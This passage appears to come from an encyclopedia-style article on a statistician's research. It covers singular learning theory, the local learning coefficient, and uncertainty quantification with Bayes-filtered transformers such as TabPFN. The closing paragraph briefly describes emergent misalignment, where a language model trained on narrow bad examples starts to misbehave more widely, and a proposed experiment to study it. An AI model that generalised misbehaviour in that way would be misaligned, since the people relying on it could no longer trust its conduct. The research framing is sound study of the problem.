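| 900–6,500 | It began to use word order and to predict common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to attend to the previous token; estimated λ fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text |
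| After 17,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

The regression model first predicted zero regardless of its examples, then learned to use them. In the next two stages it became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many weights in its normalisation layers shrank to zero. The estimated λ fell sharply, perhaps because those weights no longer affected its predictions. Statistics based on curvature did not show clear boundaries between the stages.

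The falls in λ are a problem for the analogy with Bayesian learning, since in the standard account the posterior moves to lower loss and higher λ as data accumulate. A fall in λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say there is still no full explanation. They found similar stages when they repeated the training from other random starts. They did not test whether changes in λ cause changes in behaviour, and they replaced "Drives" with "and" in the title of the 2025 journal version.

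According to the paper's statement of contributions, Murfet had the idea of dividing training by the λ curve and coordinated the project, while Jesse Hoogland and George Wang, both of Timaeus, led the experiments. Wei advised on technical details, including the assumptions behind the estimator, and helped with the writing.

The method is relevant to AI safety because it can detect a change inside a network before anyone knows what to look for, though researchers still have to work out what changed. Murfet says alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, motivates most of his research. Wei appears to have made no public statement on AI safety or alignment.

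### Choosing a model to fine-tune

With Michael Munn of Google Research, Wei used the same measure to choose which saved version of a network, or checkpoint, would adapt best to a new task. Developers usually train a network on a large general data set and then fine-tune it on a smaller one for a particular task. In *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, Munn and Wei (2024) prefer the checkpoint with the lowest free energy in its neighbourhood. Free energy combines the checkpoint's loss with λ log n, so a checkpoint with a slightly higher loss can be preferred if its λ is low enough.

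The relevant free energy is the one on the new task, whose data may not be available yet. Munn and Wei prove that the free energy on the original data is, to leading order, an upper bound on it if the new data are not too different and λ is no higher on the new task. They then trained ResNet-18 on 64 classes of images and fine-tuned it on 20 others. Free energy had a correlation of −0.82 with accuracy after fine-tuning on all the new classes, and −0.89 when the network saw only five examples of each of five classes. The better of two rival measures, geometric complexity, had correlations of −0.77 and −0.44.

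The theorem does not explain these figures, because the 20 new classes in the experiment were absent from the original training, and Munn and Wei say their bound becomes infinite if, for example, the original data show only horses and the new data only cars. They also say the calculation is still difficult for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Larger models

Researchers have since applied the local learning coefficient and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the answers of other models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined what the estimator measures at this size in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. In Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, the usual γ let the sampler move each weight by several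 times its size, which changed the model's predictions. A γ large enough to prevent this made the samples depend only on the γ term, so they contained no information about the loss.

Their analysis also casts doubt on some low estimates for smaller networks. If the loss has curvature μ along some direction, that direction adds

½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

to the estimate, instead of the full 1/2. Lau and colleagues had reported a λ of about 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million weights, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits with γ = 100. With those settings, a direction with a curvature of 0.018 counts for only half its true value, and flatter ones for less. Some of the reduction from 930,000, half the number of weights, may therefore come from γ and not from singularities.

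Ji and colleagues instead sampled only weights that preserve the model's predictions, one component at a time. They tested this on closing nested brackets, a task for which they had already identified the responsible components by switching off parts of the model. Across 154 checkpoints, changes in a component's overall curvature correlated with changes in its effect on the task (median rank correlation 0.51), but most of this reflected a trend across the whole model. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component. It followed changes in effect across the components as a group, but not the growth of a component already in the bracket-matching circuit.

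## Present research: transformers as Bayesian predictors

Around May 2025, Wei changed the subject of her talks. Her web page *Recent & Upcoming Talks* lists 14 from January 2024 to April 2025, all on singular learning theory or work that grew out of it. In May 2025 she spoke about the toy model of superposition at a conference in Chapel Hill for the 70th birthday of her former adviser J. S. Marron, and gave a talk at University College London called "What Is Prediction For? Turning Pre-Trained Transformers into Bayesian Engines". The five later talks on the list, the last dated April 2026, are all about transformers as Bayesian predictors.

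Wei's earlier research dealt with the posterior over the weights of singular models. Her new research instead starts from a trained transformer's predictions and works back to the posterior they imply. She had already judged a posterior by its predictions in a 2024 paper with her doctoral student Kenyon Ng on choosing the temperature of a Bayesian network's posterior.

### Total uncertainty and its two parts

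A Bayes-filtered transformer learns from artificial sequences. To generate each one, a computer draws a parameter, such as a coin's chance of heads, from a prior and then draws observations that depend on that parameter. The transformer predicts the next observation at every position, and its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observation that followed.

Under a uniform prior, the training sequences that begin with 5 heads and 27 tails come from many different coins. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is the share of these sequences in which the next toss is heads, which by Bayes' rule is the posterior predictive probability. With enough capacity and training, the network therefore learns the posterior predictive distribution, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

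For this coin, the posterior is a Beta(6, 28) distribution with mean 6/34, or 0.176. If θ is the coin's unknown chance of heads and heads counts as 1, the variance of the next toss has two parts:

average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ = 0.141 + 0.004 = 0.145

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the coin toss itself, which remains however much data there is. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more tosses. The transformer outputs only 0.176, which is enough to calculate the total of 0.145 but not to split that total into its two parts. It would give the same output after a million tosses with 17.6% heads, when almost no epistemic uncertainty would be left.

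The division matters when someone uses the forecasts to decide where to collect more data. Bayesian optimisation, for example, searches for the best design through a series of expensive trials. A program that selects designs with high total uncertainty will waste trials on those whose results are merely noisy.

Much of Wei's recent work concerns TabPFN, a Bayes-filtered transformer for tables of data, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. They trained it on artificial tables from a wide range of random processes. Given a new table, it predicts missing labels in one pass, without retraining. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, assessed its total uncertainty by comparing its prediction intervals with those of Gaussian processes, a standard Bayesian method for fitting functions. The Gaussian processes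 often did better when data were scarce.

### TabMGP: generating the missing data

Wei and Ng's first paper on the problem appeared in October 2025. Their coauthors were David Frazier of Monash, Jeremias Knoblauch of University College London and Edwin Fong of the University of Hong Kong. Fong introduced the underlying idea, the martingale posterior, with Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker in 2023. If a table contained the whole population, one could calculate any quantity of interest exactly, so the uncertainty comes from the missing rows. The method fills in those rows many times and records how much the calculated quantity varies.

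Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *TabMGP*, use TabPFN to do this:

1. Pick an existing row at random and copy its features into a new row.
2. Draw a label for the new row from TabPFN's forecast and add the completed row to the table.
3. Repeat this, usually 500 times, then calculate the quantity of interest from the enlarged table.

Each run gives one draw from the posterior, and they used 100 runs. If the forecasts for the coin were exact, the final share of heads across long runs would follow a Beta(6, 28) distribution. In the experiments, the quantity of interest was the set of coefficients in a linear or logistic regression, though in general it need not be a parameter of TabPFN.

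Ng and colleagues tested the method on 11 artificial and 19 real data sources, drawing 100 data sets from each. For every data set they formed a 95% credible set, a region that holds 95% of the posterior probability, and checked whether it contained the true coefficients. For 22 of the 30 sources, it did so at least 95 times in 100. The lowest count was 78, for one of the four artificial logistic regressions. On those four, the sets from a plain normal approximation were somewhat larger but contained the true coefficients at least 96 times in 100.

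The method did best on real data with many coefficients and few rows. On a wine classification task, its sets contained the truth 93 times, compared with 91 for the normal approximation, whose sets were more than twice as large by the paper's measure. The standard Bayesian posterior's sets contained the truth only 9 times, but this was a weak comparison because the posterior's prior was the normal approximation fitted to the same data. The posterior therefore counted the data twice and was overconfident.

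TabMGP is also slow. One draw takes about 70 seconds for categorical outcomes and 200 seconds for continuous ones, so 100 draws take roughly two to six hours unless they run in parallel. The standard Bayesian computation took less than a minute.

### The martingale condition

Generating data in this way makes sense only if the answer settles down as the runs get longer. Earlier theory guaranteed this with the martingale condition, under which the expected forecast after one more observation equals the present forecast. The exact forecast for the coin satisfies it. It now stands at 6/34, and would rise to 7/35 after a head or fall to 6/35 after a tail. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

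(6/34) × (7/35) + (28/34) × (6/35) = 6/34

A trained transformer only approximates the exact forecast, so its predictions may drift as it reads data it generated itself. Wei's papers credit Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer of LMU Munich with finding that TabPFN violates the condition. A later version of Nagler and Rügamer's paper cites a 2024 study by Fabian Falck and colleagues that found violations in large language models.

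Ng and colleagues reply that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They also tested a weaker condition, which allows drift at each step as long as the sizes of the drifts have a finite sum. The sum was still growing after 1,000 generated labels, but by then the drifts were smaller than TabPFN's numerical precision, so they could not distinguish real drift from rounding error. As a more practical check, they tracked the regression coefficients during the runs, which levelled off within 500 steps for most data sources and within 1,000 for the slower ones. Together with the coverage results, this is good evidence that the method works on tables like those they tested. It does not prove that the runs converge, and Ng and colleagues advise caution whenever the coefficients fail to level off.

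Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, avoid the problem by using TabPFN only once, for the initial forecast at a given row. After each simulated label, a simple formula shifts the forecast slightly towards that label, in a way that satisfies the martingale condition exactly. On eight real data sets, their 90% intervals for a high quantile of the outcome had coverage between 79% and 99%, and took 5 to 21 seconds per data set to compute. The bootstrap, which reruns TabPFN on resampled data, had coverage between 57% and 90%. The true quantiles were unknown, so they measured coverage against a second TabPFN forecast based on four times as much data.

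The drawback of this faster method is that the formula, not TabPFN, determines how the forecast responds to new data. The spread of the posterior depends on a step size that Nagler and Rügamer set from the numbers of rows and features. When they tried the usual step size from earlier work, the intervals became much too narrow. They describe the Wei group's algorithms as orders of magnitude slower, but note that the two approaches estimate different quantities. For example, TabMGP describes a whole population, while their method describes the outcome for one kind of row.

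### Measuring uncertainty from changes in the forecast

In February 2026, Wei and Ng published a method that keeps TabPFN throughout but generates no data. They developed it with Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone of Bocconi University and Judith Rousseau of Paris Dauphine and Oxford. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, a revised and retitled version, feed the existing rows to the transformer one at a time and record how much each new row changes the forecast. If Δₖ is the change at row k, they calculate

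V = (1/n) × (1²Δ₁² + 2²Δ₂² + … + n²Δₙ²)

and take V/n as the epistemic variance. Subtracting it from the total leaves the aleatoric part. The factor k² is there because the kth row normally moves a forecast by an amount proportional to 1/k.

For the coin, toss k changes the exact forecast by the previous forecast's error divided by k + 2. Over a long sequence, V therefore approaches the variance of a single toss, which is about 0.145 here. Dividing that by 32 gives 0.0045, close to the exact epistemic variance of 0.0042.

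The justification is a central limit theorem. Given the data so far, the forecast's eventual value is approximately normal, with mean equal to the present forecast and variance V/n. Let bₖ be the expected change in the forecast at step k. The martingale condition requires every bₖ to be zero, but the theorem does not need this. The first version of the paper required the absolute values of the bₖ to have a finite expected sum. The revision instead uses what Fortini and colleagues call signed conditions, under which positive and negative drifts may cancel. The remaining drift, bₙ + bₙ₊₁ + …, must shrink to zero faster than 1/√n. The squared changes must also settle into a regular pattern.

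Fortini and colleagues checked these conditions only on two small transformers trained on coin tosses, where they could calculate the drift exactly. Each transformer generated 16 sequences of about 10,000 tosses. The average drift shrank roughly as k^(−1.16) in one and k^(−1.11) in the other. The earlier version of the theorem requires the drift to shrink faster than k^(−1.5), so neither transformer satisfied it, but both were consistent with the signed conditions. This supports the new theorem, although Fortini and colleagues judged the plots by eye and no finite sequence can confirm a limit. The transformer with less training was also overconfident about coins that nearly always land on the same side. On TabPFN, random error had obscured the results of their tests of the earlier conditions, and they did not test the new ones.

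For TabPFN, then, the evidence is again coverage. Fortini and colleagues drew 50 artificial data sets of each kind, with ten features, and compared their 95% bands with Nagler and Rügamer's. The table gives the coverage at single points and, in brackets, for all points at once:

| Data | Rows | Fortini and colleagues | Nagler and Rügamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 97% (88%) | 98% (100%) |
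| Linear | 1,000 | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Counts | 200 | 87% (48%) | 30% (10%) |
| Counts | 1,000 | 98% (96%) | 7% (0%) |

On the linear data with 1,000 rows, Nagler and Rügamer's bands were about twice as wide at single points as those of Fortini and colleagues (0.55 against 0.25). The comparison suits Fortini and colleagues' method, which estimates the probabilities of events directly, while Nagler and Rügamer designed theirs for means and quantiles. Nagler and Rügamer's convergence result also assumes a continuous outcome, so it does not cover counts. But Fortini and colleagues' method needs a fair amount of data. With 200 rows of counts, its bands missed part of the true curve about half the time.

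Unlike TabPFN's final forecast, the result depends on the order of the rows, so Fortini and colleagues shuffle them first. The method needs one pass of TabPFN for each row, and the total computation grows with the cube of the number of rows.

A more serious weakness is that epistemic uncertainty came out low far from the data in two classification examples, when it should be high there. TabPFN gives every class the same probability in such regions, and new rows elsewhere hardly change that forecast, so the method counts the uncertainty as aleatoric. Fortini and colleagues suggest that this could help in searches that ought to stay near known cases, such as those for stable molecules, but it is a defect for anyone who wants a warning about unfamiliar cases.

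### Recovering a transformer's prior

Training never reaches the ideal, so a transformer's predictions may imply a different prior from the one that produced its training data. In July 2026, Wei and her Monash colleagues Afiq Aswadi and Haotong Ma proposed a way to identify the implied prior. Researchers had usually compared a transformer's predictions with those of candidate Bayesian models, but different posteriors can give the same prediction. For example, a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss fits both a coin known to be fair and a coin equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

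Letting the transformer continue the sequence several times separates these cases, since the first coin would give about half heads in every run and the second would give either all heads or all tails. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, call this predictive Monte Carlo, which Fortini and Petrone introduced in 2020. Sequences generated without any starting data give draws from the transformer's implicit prior, and continuations of given data give draws from its implicit posterior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei tested the technique on a transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior. They generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each after 5 heads and 27 tails, and the shares of heads closely followed the Beta(6, 28) distribution. Without starting data, the shares were close to uniform.

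They then trained transformers on three kinds of task: drawing coloured balls from urns, linear regression, and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. Each transformer's training data came from a fixed number of tasks, such as eight urns. The transformer's implicit prior might contain only those eight urns (memorising) or cover all possible urns (generalising).

With few tasks, the recovered priors matched the training tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the posteriors moved from memorising towards generalising, as Allan Raventós and colleagues had found in 2023 by comparing predictions. With intermediate numbers, the transformers first came close to generalising and later in training turned to memorising, as Liam Carroll, Murfet and colleagues had reported for linear regression in 2025. The paper's best evidence that the method adds something comes from the urns,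 where the shift with the number of tasks showed in the recovered posterior but not in the predictions.

Aswadi and colleagues trained a regression transformer on eight tasks, then gave it data from a new one. The recovered posterior matched neither the one expected from memorising nor the one expected from generalising. The transformer may differ from both, or its generated data may not settle down as the method requires. They did not check the conditions for settling down and say they do not know which explanation is right. For now, the method is most reliable where there is a known answer to compare against.

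This paper brings Wei's research closest to AI safety. The Alignment Project, a programme of the UK AI Security Institute, funded the work. Aswadi and colleagues propose using small transformers to study emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely. They would train a transformer on a mixture of behavioural personas and track its implicit posterior over them before, during and after exposure to bad examples. They have not run this experiment, and they say it is unknown whether the method would work on large language models.
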